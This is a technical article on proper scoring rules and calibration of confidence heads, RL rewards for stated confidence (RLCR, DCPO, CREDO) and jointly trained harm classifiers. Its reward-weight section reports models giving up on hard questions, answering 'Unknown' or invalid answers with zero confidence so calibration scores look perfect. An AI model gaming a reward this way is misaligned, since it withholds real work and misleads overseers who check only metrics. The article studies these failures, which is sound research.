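A head's features limit what it can predict, and its loss determines which prediction it learns to make from those features. Heads that output probabilities are usually trained with cross-entropy or squared error, because both are proper scoring rules.

### Which losses reward the true probability

Suppose an event, such as a wrong answer, has probability p, and the head outputs q. A scoring rule S gives a penalty of S(q, 1) if the event happens and S(q, 0) if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

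E(q) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if q = p minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if q = p is the only output that does. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

For the Brier score the proof takes two lines:

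p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero only when q = p. The second term is the penalty that remains even then.

The log score, which is the same as cross-entropy, takes two lines as well:

E(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

dE/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is at q = p.

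Absolute error looks just as reasonable but is improper:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is linear in q, so the best output is 0 whenever p is below 0.5 and 1 whenever p is above it. If 20% of answers are wrong, an output of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.32, while an output of 0 has an expected loss of 0.2. A head trained on absolute error would therefore learn to output 0 or 1 instead of p.

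Classification error is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the output falls (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). A developer who picks a checkpoint by accuracy therefore can't distinguish a head that outputs 0.01 from one that outputs 0.49.

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to the same output, but these rules can rank imperfect outputs differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that more data doesn't resolve the difference. If 5% of requests are harmful, a head that always outputs 0.001 has a better Brier score than one that always outputs 0.15 (0.050 against 0.058). The second head has the better log score (0.25 against 0.35) because the log score penalizes a near-zero output much more heavily when the request is harmful.

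These proofs also assume p is fixed. Rewards that combine a model's correctness with a scoring rule need another condition, because the model can change p by giving a different answer.

### The guarantee stops at the features

A head receives only the hidden state h, so a strictly proper scoring rule gives it the lowest expected penalty when it outputs q = P(Y = 1 | h), the frequency of the event among all inputs with the same h. This output is calibrated no matter how little information h contains about Y. If training on the main loss gives every input the same h, the rule trains the head to output the event's overall frequency.

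Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that losing information worsens the best achievable score under a strictly proper rule, unless that information added nothing about the outcome, in which case the score stays the same.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a general rule for measuring such losses at each stage of processing. Let c be the frequency of the event among inputs that get the same output, and let p_h and p_x be its probability given the features and given the original input. For a head on a backbone, their rule splits the expected Brier score into four parts:

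E[(q − Y)²] = E[(q − c)²] + E[(c − p_h)²] + E[(p_h − p_x)²] + E[p_x(1 − p_x)]

The first part is miscalibration, which a developer can reduce by adjusting the outputs after training. The second comes from information that the features contain but the head doesn't use, so reducing it requires a better head. The third comes from information that the backbone discarded, which only a change to the backbone can recover. The fourth is the uncertainty that remains even with the whole input. A proper loss applied behind a stop-gradient can reduce only the first two parts. In joint training, it can also reduce the third, as far as the main loss allows.

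### Two calibrated heads

Suppose an assistant answers 900 questions and gets 180 wrong, or 20%. An error predictor that always outputs 0.2 has a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose the features separate 600 easier questions, of which the assistant gets 5% wrong, from 300 harder ones, of which it gets 50% wrong. A head that outputs 0.05 and 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is ⅔ × 0.0475 + ⅓ × 0.25 = 0.115 and its AUROC is 0.81. A person who checks the 300 answers scored 0.5 will find 150 of the 180 errors. With the constant head, they would have to pick 300 at random and would find about 60.

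Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score shows where the difference of 0.045 comes from. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it by grouping cases with the same output. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the cases, with output qₖ and observed frequency fₖ, and let b be the overall frequency. By the same algebra as in the proof above, the average score within a group is (qₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging over the groups, and using the fact that Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)², gives

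Brier = Σ wₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability penalizes miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the score of a head that always outputs the overall frequency. For the head with two outputs, resolution is ⅔ × 0.15² + ⅓ × 0.3² = 0.045, which is the whole difference between the two heads' scores.

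The table adds a third head, which separates the same two groups but outputs 0.2 and 0.8.

| Outputs | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.81 |

The third head has the same Brier score as the constant head and a much worse ECE, but it is far more useful. Replacing its two outputs with the observed frequencies would lower its Brier score to 0.115, whereas adjusting a constant output cannot add resolution.

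*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the same split works for any strictly proper score. With the log score, resolution is the mutual information between the output and the label. Here that is 0.137, so cross-entropy falls from 0.500 for the constant head to 0.363 for the calibrated head with two outputs.

### Too few positives

The guarantee applies to the average over unlimited data, but a harm classifier's training data may contain few harmful requests of any one kind. Suppose 1% of requests of some type are harmful, and the training data contain 100 requests of that type. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is harmful, in which case an output of 0 minimizes the training loss for that type. Under the log score, that output would incur an infinite penalty on any later harmful request of the same type.

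Such errors barely show in overall scores. If 1% of all requests are harmful, a head that always outputs 0 has a Brier score of 0.01 and an ECE of 0.01. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) reports that Wallace and Dahabreh found that classifiers underestimated the probability of rare classes even when overall calibration looked good. They proposed computing the Brier score separately for positives and negatives. The head that always outputs 0 then scores 0 on the negatives and 1, the worst possible score, on the positives. The two scores are useful only together, because a head that always outputs 1 would score perfectly on the positives.

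### What class weights do to the probabilities

Developers often deal with rare positives by counting each one w times in the loss. The expected log score becomes −w·p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q), which is lowest when

q/(1 − q) = w · p/(1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds by w. To recover the probability, a developer computes

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC is the same with or without the correction. Weighting errors 4 to 1 in the example above would turn outputs of 0.05 and 0.5 into about 0.17 and 0.8, close to the third head in the table.

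In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) showed that the formula holds for any smooth, strictly proper loss and tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with equal weights and with positives weighted 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. Only the equally weighted networks gave calibrated outputs. The others were off by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts, and the correction restored their calibration. A single small head may follow the formula less closely, because they averaged several networks at each setting, which tends to improve calibration on its own.

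Discarding negatives at random has the same effect as weighting, so the same correction applies if a developer keeps one in every w negatives. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that this correction does not account for errors in the underlying model. The correction also fails when the developer adds artificial positives. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested it on tree-based classifiers trained with SMOTE, a method that creates new positives by interpolating between real ones, and ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. The formula assumes that only the frequency of positives has changed, but SMOTE also changes what they look like. The same problem could affect a harm classifier trained on requests that a language model wrote, because their wording may differ from that of real harmful requests.

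Weighting can also make a network learn less. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared training with 99-to-1 weights against training without weights and adjusting the outputs afterward. The measure was the weighted loss, which should have favored weighted training. For pneumonia, the loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with adjusting afterward. Adjusting afterward also did better on average in the six other comparisons.

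They explain that heavy weights push most outputs close to 1. With w = 99, true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 give outputs of 0.977 and 0.993, so learning to tell them apart barely lowers the loss. Giving rare words more weight did make the heads work in Dingeto's experiment. This may be because most of the words were rare, and Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. The heads' loss also had to compete with a language-modeling loss. A reasonable approach is to start without weights, add them if the head collapses, and then correct the outputs.

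### Ranking losses and old labels

Ranking losses, such as the one Kirchhof and colleagues used for their uncertainty head, are not scoring rules for probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The usual way to calibrate scores from a head trained with such a loss is isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function of the score to held-out labeled data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that this kind of adjustment leaves AUROC unchanged, apart from ties.

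Labels from an older policy also distort the probabilities, though this can sometimes be corrected. Suppose an error predictor learned from an assistant that got 40% of answers wrong, and the current assistant gets 20% wrong. If only the frequency of errors has changed, Bayes' rule can correct the predictor's outputs, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains. The odds of an error have fallen from 0.667 to 0.25, so the correction multiplies each output's odds by 0.375, which changes an output of 0.5 to 0.27. The correction doesn't work if the assistant has stopped making some kinds of errors but not others.

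### When training stops short

Even with plenty of data and current labels, minimizing a proper loss can still produce a miscalibrated head. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one feature, x, and two equally common classes. Negatives are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and positives between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. A linear harm classifier is effectively a logistic regression, so it can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these probabilities. The curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated, but its loss is still lower than that of a constant prediction of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated.

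Under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs can lower the expected loss. So if a simple adjustment fitted on one held-out set lowers the loss on another, the head was miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large networks are often calibrated because training has already made such easy improvements. That argument is weaker for a small head whose features keep changing, since the head may always lag behind its optimum.

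It also matters when training stops. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked calibration error and refinement error, which is uncertainty minus resolution, while an image classifier trained. The two errors reached their minimums at different times, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss minimized neither. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by its loss after temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one fitted number, and then keeping that adjustment. In joint training, the best checkpoint for the head may also differ from the best one for the main task.

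### What to track during joint training

Suppose the head with outputs of 0.05 and 0.5 keeps training while the main loss gradually erases the difference between easy and hard questions. If the head adjusts quickly enough, its outputs drift toward 0.2 and continue to match the observed frequencies. AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.5 and the Brier score rises from 0.115 to 0.16, but ECE stays at zero.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, produced this failure deliberately. They replaced an image classifier's confidence on every image with one constant, its average accuracy on a separate set. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. But the log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275. Most of the 1.45 log loss comes from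 spreading the remaining probability evenly over the 999 other classes, so a head with a single output would show a smaller increase.

Something similar can happen by accident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to a language model's final layer to predict whether its answers were right. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, compared with 0.10 for the probe. But the probe's AUROC was 0.55 and its Brier score was 0.24. Since the model was right 63% of the time, a constant output of 0.63 would have had a slightly better Brier score, about 0.233.

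A falling Brier score can also mislead. If the assistant's error rate drops from 20% to 10%, a collapsed head that always outputs 0.1 scores 0.09, which is better than the useful head's earlier 0.115. A head's score should instead be compared with b(1 − b), where b is the current error rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this benchmark to define a useful forecast. To beat it, a forecast's resolution must exceed its reliability term.

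Resolution and reliability are therefore worth tracking separately, on held-out data with realistic class frequencies and labels from the current model. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) does this without choosing bins. It recalibrates the outputs, then measures miscalibration as the resulting improvement in score and discrimination as the recalibrated outputs' advantage over a constant prediction. Neither number can be negative, so a small positive discrimination may be noise.

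The remaining metrics to track are AUROC and recall at the operator's false-positive rate. Periodically fitting a fresh head shows where a loss of resolution comes from. The table shows what to expect from three common failures.

| Failure | ECE | Resolution and AUROC | Fresh head on the same backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs become too extreme, ranking intact | Rises | Unchanged | Does no better at ranking |
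| Head collapses to the overall frequency, features intact | Near zero | Fall to 0 and 0.5 | Recovers the ranking |
| Backbone discards the information, head keeps up | Near zero | Fall | Does not recover the ranking |

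## Confidence reports trained together with answers in reinforcement learning

A language model can also report its confidence by writing a number, such as 0.8, after its answer. The same output layer produces both, without a separate confidence head, and a single reinforcement learning run can train both. A proper scoring rule is no longer enough on its own, because the model also chooses the answer.

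### What a correctness-only reward does to confidence

The usual reward for math or factual questions is y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model writes its answer first and then a confidence q. The reward doesn't depend on q, so it adds nothing to the expected gradient for q and doesn't penalize overconfidence. The reported confidence can still drift as training changes the shared weights.

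In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on math problems using GRPO and a reward based only on correctness. Its mean confidence on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They attribute this to the objective. The expected reward is the total probability of correct responses, so training can concentrate nearly all the probability on one response. This does no harm on questions the model can solve, but it also makes the model confident in wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

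That argument is about the probabilities a model assigns to its own text, and the evidence on confidence written as a number is more mixed. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence as the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five math benchmarks, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they computed confidence from token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when the model wrote the number. The 0.362 is doubtful, because they list the whole ECE as 0.248, and a part can't exceed the whole. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. Before training, its written confidence already averaged 0.983, though only 47.3% of its answers were right. After training on correctness alone, its written confidence averaged 0.974 and 60.2% of its answers were right.

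The harm is clearer outside the training domain. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points while confidence stayed high. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### RLCR's reward

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier penalty from the correctness reward:

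reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

E[reward] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, the answer's probability of being right, and that maximum is p². With calibrated reports, an answer that is more likely to be right therefore always has a higher expected reward. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong.

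*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets RLCR's reward in terms of deciding whether to use an answer. Suppose an operator uses an answer only if its confidence q is at least t, and a used answer scores 1 − t if it is right (y = 1) and −t if it is wrong (y = 0). Averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, the score is qy − q²/2, which is half of RLCR's reward.

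### How heavy the penalty can be

Multiply the Brier penalty by a weight λ. At the calibrated report, the expected reward becomes

p − λp(1 − p) = (1 − λ)p + λp²

Near p = 0, the expected reward has slope 1 − λ, so if λ is above 1, an answer with a small chance of being right earns less than one with no chance. With λ = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so an honest attempt earns more only if its chance of being right is above 50%. Here λ can change which answer earns the most, whereas in the earlier examples it set the balance between two tasks.

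The log score has this problem at any weight. With a weight of 1, the expected reward at the calibrated report is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If a model is correct with probability p and reports p as its confidence, a reward of 1 for correctness plus the log score gives an expected reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is −0.31 at p = 0.3 and stays negative until p reaches about 0.65. With weight λ on the log score, the slope of the expected reward in p is 1 − λ log((1 − p)/p), which is negative for small enough p, so the expected reward can fall as accuracy rises. Damani and colleagues prove the general condition for avoiding this: at any reported confidence, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most the reward for correctness. The difference between the penalties is 1 − 2p for the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, but it has no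 upper limit for the log score.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested these limits on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing, and on DeepMath, a set of math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
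|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 42.6% |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log penalty with a weight of 0.19 caused no such loss. In theory, it is safe as long as the probability of a correct answer stays above 1/203.

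Models don't always learn to exploit this loophole. A Brier weight of 2 hardly affected accuracy on another math dataset or on the original HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues found that results with the log score also depended on the task. On HotpotQA, the model still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, compared with 62.1% under the Brier version. But in a game of guessing the next draw from five options, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Its accuracy, ECE and Brier score in the game were all 0, so a developer who checked only calibration would have mistaken the failure for a perfect result.

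RLCR's weight of 1 is exactly at the limit, which leaves little incentive to get hard questions right. For a reported confidence q, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². The difference is 2q, which is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.1 at 0.05. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that the two rewards are equal at q = 0, which may make learning sensitive to the training data, and proposes a reward that always keeps right answers at least 1 above wrong ones. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that the size of the gap matters. One of their rewards satisfies the theoretical conditions but has about half of RLCR's gap at low confidence. It reached only 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, although it did nearly as well as RLCR's reward on the other datasets.

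### RLCR against separate classifiers and a probe

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score.

They compared RLCR with ways of adding confidence to a model trained only for correctness. Each classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model that read the question and the first model's solution. The linear probe is the one described earlier. Answer probability is the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The "other" columns give averages over six other datasets of trivia, math, science and common sense.

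| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, other | ECE | ECE, other | AUROC | AUROC, other | Brier | Brier, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| + cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| + squared-error classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
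| + probe | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| + answer probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

These results are evidence for joint training. RLCR had the lowest calibration error, lost less than one point of accuracy on HotpotQA, and didn't need a second large model. Its clearest lead was in ranking answers on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no alternative exceeded 0.60. On HotpotQA, plain answer probability ranked answers best, so recalibrating it on held-out data might have made it competitive with RLCR.

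The results were closer after training on math problems. RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers had a higher AUROC, at 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR matched the classifiers' AUROC after supervised training on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. That version's accuracy on non-math datasets fell to 43.8%, largely because it put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

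Part of RLCR's advantage comes from writing the analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere, slightly worse than the cross-entropy classifier. This comparison puts RLCR at a slight disadvantage because it was trained with the analysis. Asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward matters more than the prompt.

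Damani and colleagues also tested whether confidence has to be trained alongside the answers. They took the finished correctness-only model and trained it on the Brier reward alone, applying the loss only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that correctness-only training may leave a poor starting point for learning confidence, or that the two objectives help each other.

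The main result held for other models, though less strongly for Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that joint rewards like RLCR's face a basic gradient conflict. For one question, let r be the model's accuracy over many responses and c its mean confidence. They compare gradients with the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by its effect on the probabilities of responses. Under this metric, the inner product of the gradients of r and c is Cov(y, q), which is positive if right responses tend to have higher confidence. An overconfident model needs to lower c, and the proof concludes that

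⟨accuracy gradient, calibration gradient⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(y, q) < 0

where ℓ(c, r) is the calibration loss.

The proof holds r fixed as a target, although r is the very accuracy that training is raising. A short check, which is not in the paper, gives a different answer. Take ℓ = (c − r)² and differentiate through both c and r:

⟨accuracy gradient, calibration gradient⟩ = 2(c − r)(Var(y) − Cov(y, q))

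For an overconfident model, c − r is positive. The other factor can't be negative, because Cov(y, q) equals Var(y) times the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong responses, and that gap is at most 1, so Cov(y, q) can't exceed Var(y). Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, and its mean confidence is 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Then c = 0.89, Var(y) = 0.24 and Cov(y, q) = 0.024. The product is −0.02 with r fixed but +0.21 when r can change, because getting more answers right also reduces overconfidence.

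The same method shows where RLCR's penalty can conflict with accuracy. If every response to a question has the same confidence q, the inner product between the accuracy gradient and the gradient that reduces the Brier penalty is Var(y)(2q − 1), which is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The penalty therefore pushes accuracy up while the model is overconfident, and starts to push it down once the model has learned to report low confidence on hard questions. Under the full reward, a right answer still earns more than a wrong one, but only by the 2q calculated earlier.

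This could help explain where RLCR lost accuracy in Ma and colleagues' tests. On MATH-500, a fairly easy benchmark, it scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for correctness-only training. On AIME 2024 it scored 32.8% against 42.5%.

### DCPO's separate rewards

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
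2. The reasoning and answer earn the correctness reward.
3. The confidence earns −|q − target|, where the target is halfway between the response's own correctness and the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question.
4. GRPO computes an advantage for each reward and applies it only to the tokens in that part.

If two of the eight responses are right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six. The masking determines which tokens get credit for which reward, but both gradients still update the same weights, so they can interfere.

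The table gives averages over five math benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, written confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO improves on RLCR mainly in accuracy, since their calibration errors are close. RLCR's own accuracy loss is harder to determine, because it scored 3.9 points below the correctness-only model but only 0.9 points below that model when it was also asked to write a confidence. The separate classifier was a weak baseline because it used only token probabilities, not the model's hidden states.

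Separating the rewards seems to help, though the proof doesn't show why. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. A likely reason is that a combined reward adds noise, because a confidence number that scores well by luck also reinforces the reasoning before it. They found that gradient norms fluctuated more under RLCR than under DCPO, which fits this explanation.

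DCPO's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but its confidence reward uses absolute error, which isn't proper, as Tan and colleagues note. A model minimizes expected absolute error by reporting the median of the target instead of its mean. In the example with two right answers in eight, a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones therefore does best by reporting 0.125, although its chance of being right is 0.25.

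### A rerun with different rankings

Ni and colleagues ran both methods again on Qwen3-8B and compared them with a small companion network. The companion network learns from the hidden states of the same training responses, but its loss doesn't update the language model. They trained all three on math and also tested them on factual questions.

| Method | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Factual ECE |
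|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, written confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 |
| Companion network | 63.8% | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 |

DCPO again kept more accuracy than RLCR, but this time RLCR was better calibrated. Ni and colleagues report that RLCR lost 9.9 points of accuracy and DCPO lost 5.0, compared with a model that wasn't asked for its confidence. Compared with the same model when it was asked, the losses were 6.3 and 1.4 points. Even the smaller RLCR loss is much larger than in Damani and colleagues' experiments, so the loss seems to depend on the model, the questions or the training setup. The results on factual questions also weaken the case that jointly trained confidence transfers well to new domains.

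### Confidence that barely varies

Written confidence often stays bunched at a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that before reinforcement learning, three models wrote a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR then lowered ECE without raising AUROC, which means the model shifted its average confidence but got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

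Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. If the model writes confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the gradient for that value's raw score is

πᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for writing it and ū is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.9 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in 1%. The gradient toward 0.3 is about 0.0036. If the model wrote each number half the time, it would be 0.09, or 25 times as large.

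*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run in which this problem persisted. Over 437 steps with an RLCR-style reward, Qwen3-14B's mean confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, but supervised training from the same starting model reached an ECE of 0.031.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers per question and set each confidence target halfway between the answer's own correctness and the question's success rate. The model trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, and learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. This improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

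Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, stop sampling the number altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes confidence from their raw scores at a fixed point after the answer:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_H − z_L))

In a standard language model, each raw score is a linear function of the final hidden state, so this amounts to a linear head on the shared backbone. Squared error trains the head directly, so learning doesn't depend on the model happening to write a better number. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the written reports in the tests were only as varied as if they had used fewer than ten values equally often.

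CREDO still counts as joint training because the head's gradient flows into the backbone. Fan and colleagues report that it achieves better accuracy and calibration than RLCR and DCPO on math and code. The accuracy gain also depends on giving more weight in training to answers whose correctness differs most from the predicted confidence.

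## Safety classifiers trained together with the model

A harm classifier should be easier to train alongside a language model than an uncertainty head, because a harmful request stays harmful throughout training, while the right confidence for an answer changes as the model improves. Developers still have to find labels for the classifier and make sure its output depends on its input.

### Labels, layers and rare positives

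The labels often come from public collections of conversations. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on BeaverTails, a set of about 30,000 prompts with responses. Crowdworkers labeled each pair for 14 categories of harm, and some pairs appear more than once with different labels.

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used 37,976 prompt-response pairs from another collection, WildGuardTrain. About 56% of the prompts are unsafe, so a head that labeled every prompt safe would score badly. But only 27 of the 16,674 safe prompts have an unsafe response. A head that labels every response to a safe prompt as safe is therefore right 99.8% of the time, so training puts little pressure on it to learn what an unsafe response to a safe prompt looks like.

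Elesedy and colleagues balanced the two classes by multiplying each positive term in the loss by the ratio of negatives to positives. With this weighting, the best constant output is 0.5 regardless of the share of harmful examples, and the head has to use its input to do better.

A classifier that monitors a response as the model writes it needs a label for every token. Xuan and colleagues first gave each token the label of its whole text, even though most words in a harmful answer are harmless. To correct these labels, they kept one running average of the hidden states that the head most confidently classified as safe and another of those it most confidently classified as unsafe, and gradually moved each token's label toward the class with the closer average. On prompts, F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that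 are flagged), was 76.7% without token labels, 75.8% with uncorrected ones and 78.1% with corrected ones.

The developer chooses which layer's output the head takes as input. In joint training, the head's gradient reaches only that layer and the ones before it. A head on the last layer can therefore change the whole backbone, but if the head is on a middle layer, only the main loss trains the later layers.

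### RECAP's objective

RECAP, the method behind Dingeto's word-detection experiments, trains a language model so that chosen content stays readable in its hidden states. The name stands for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". Its loss is the usual joint one, the language-modeling loss plus λ times the loss of some linear heads. On Pythia-160M, these heads read layer 6 of 12 and made two kinds of prediction:

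1. Presence heads predicted whether each target word had occurred in the last 64 tokens.
2. An identity head predicted which target word stood eight tokens back.

The text itself supplies both sets of labels, so they are free and always correct. Harm labels are neither.

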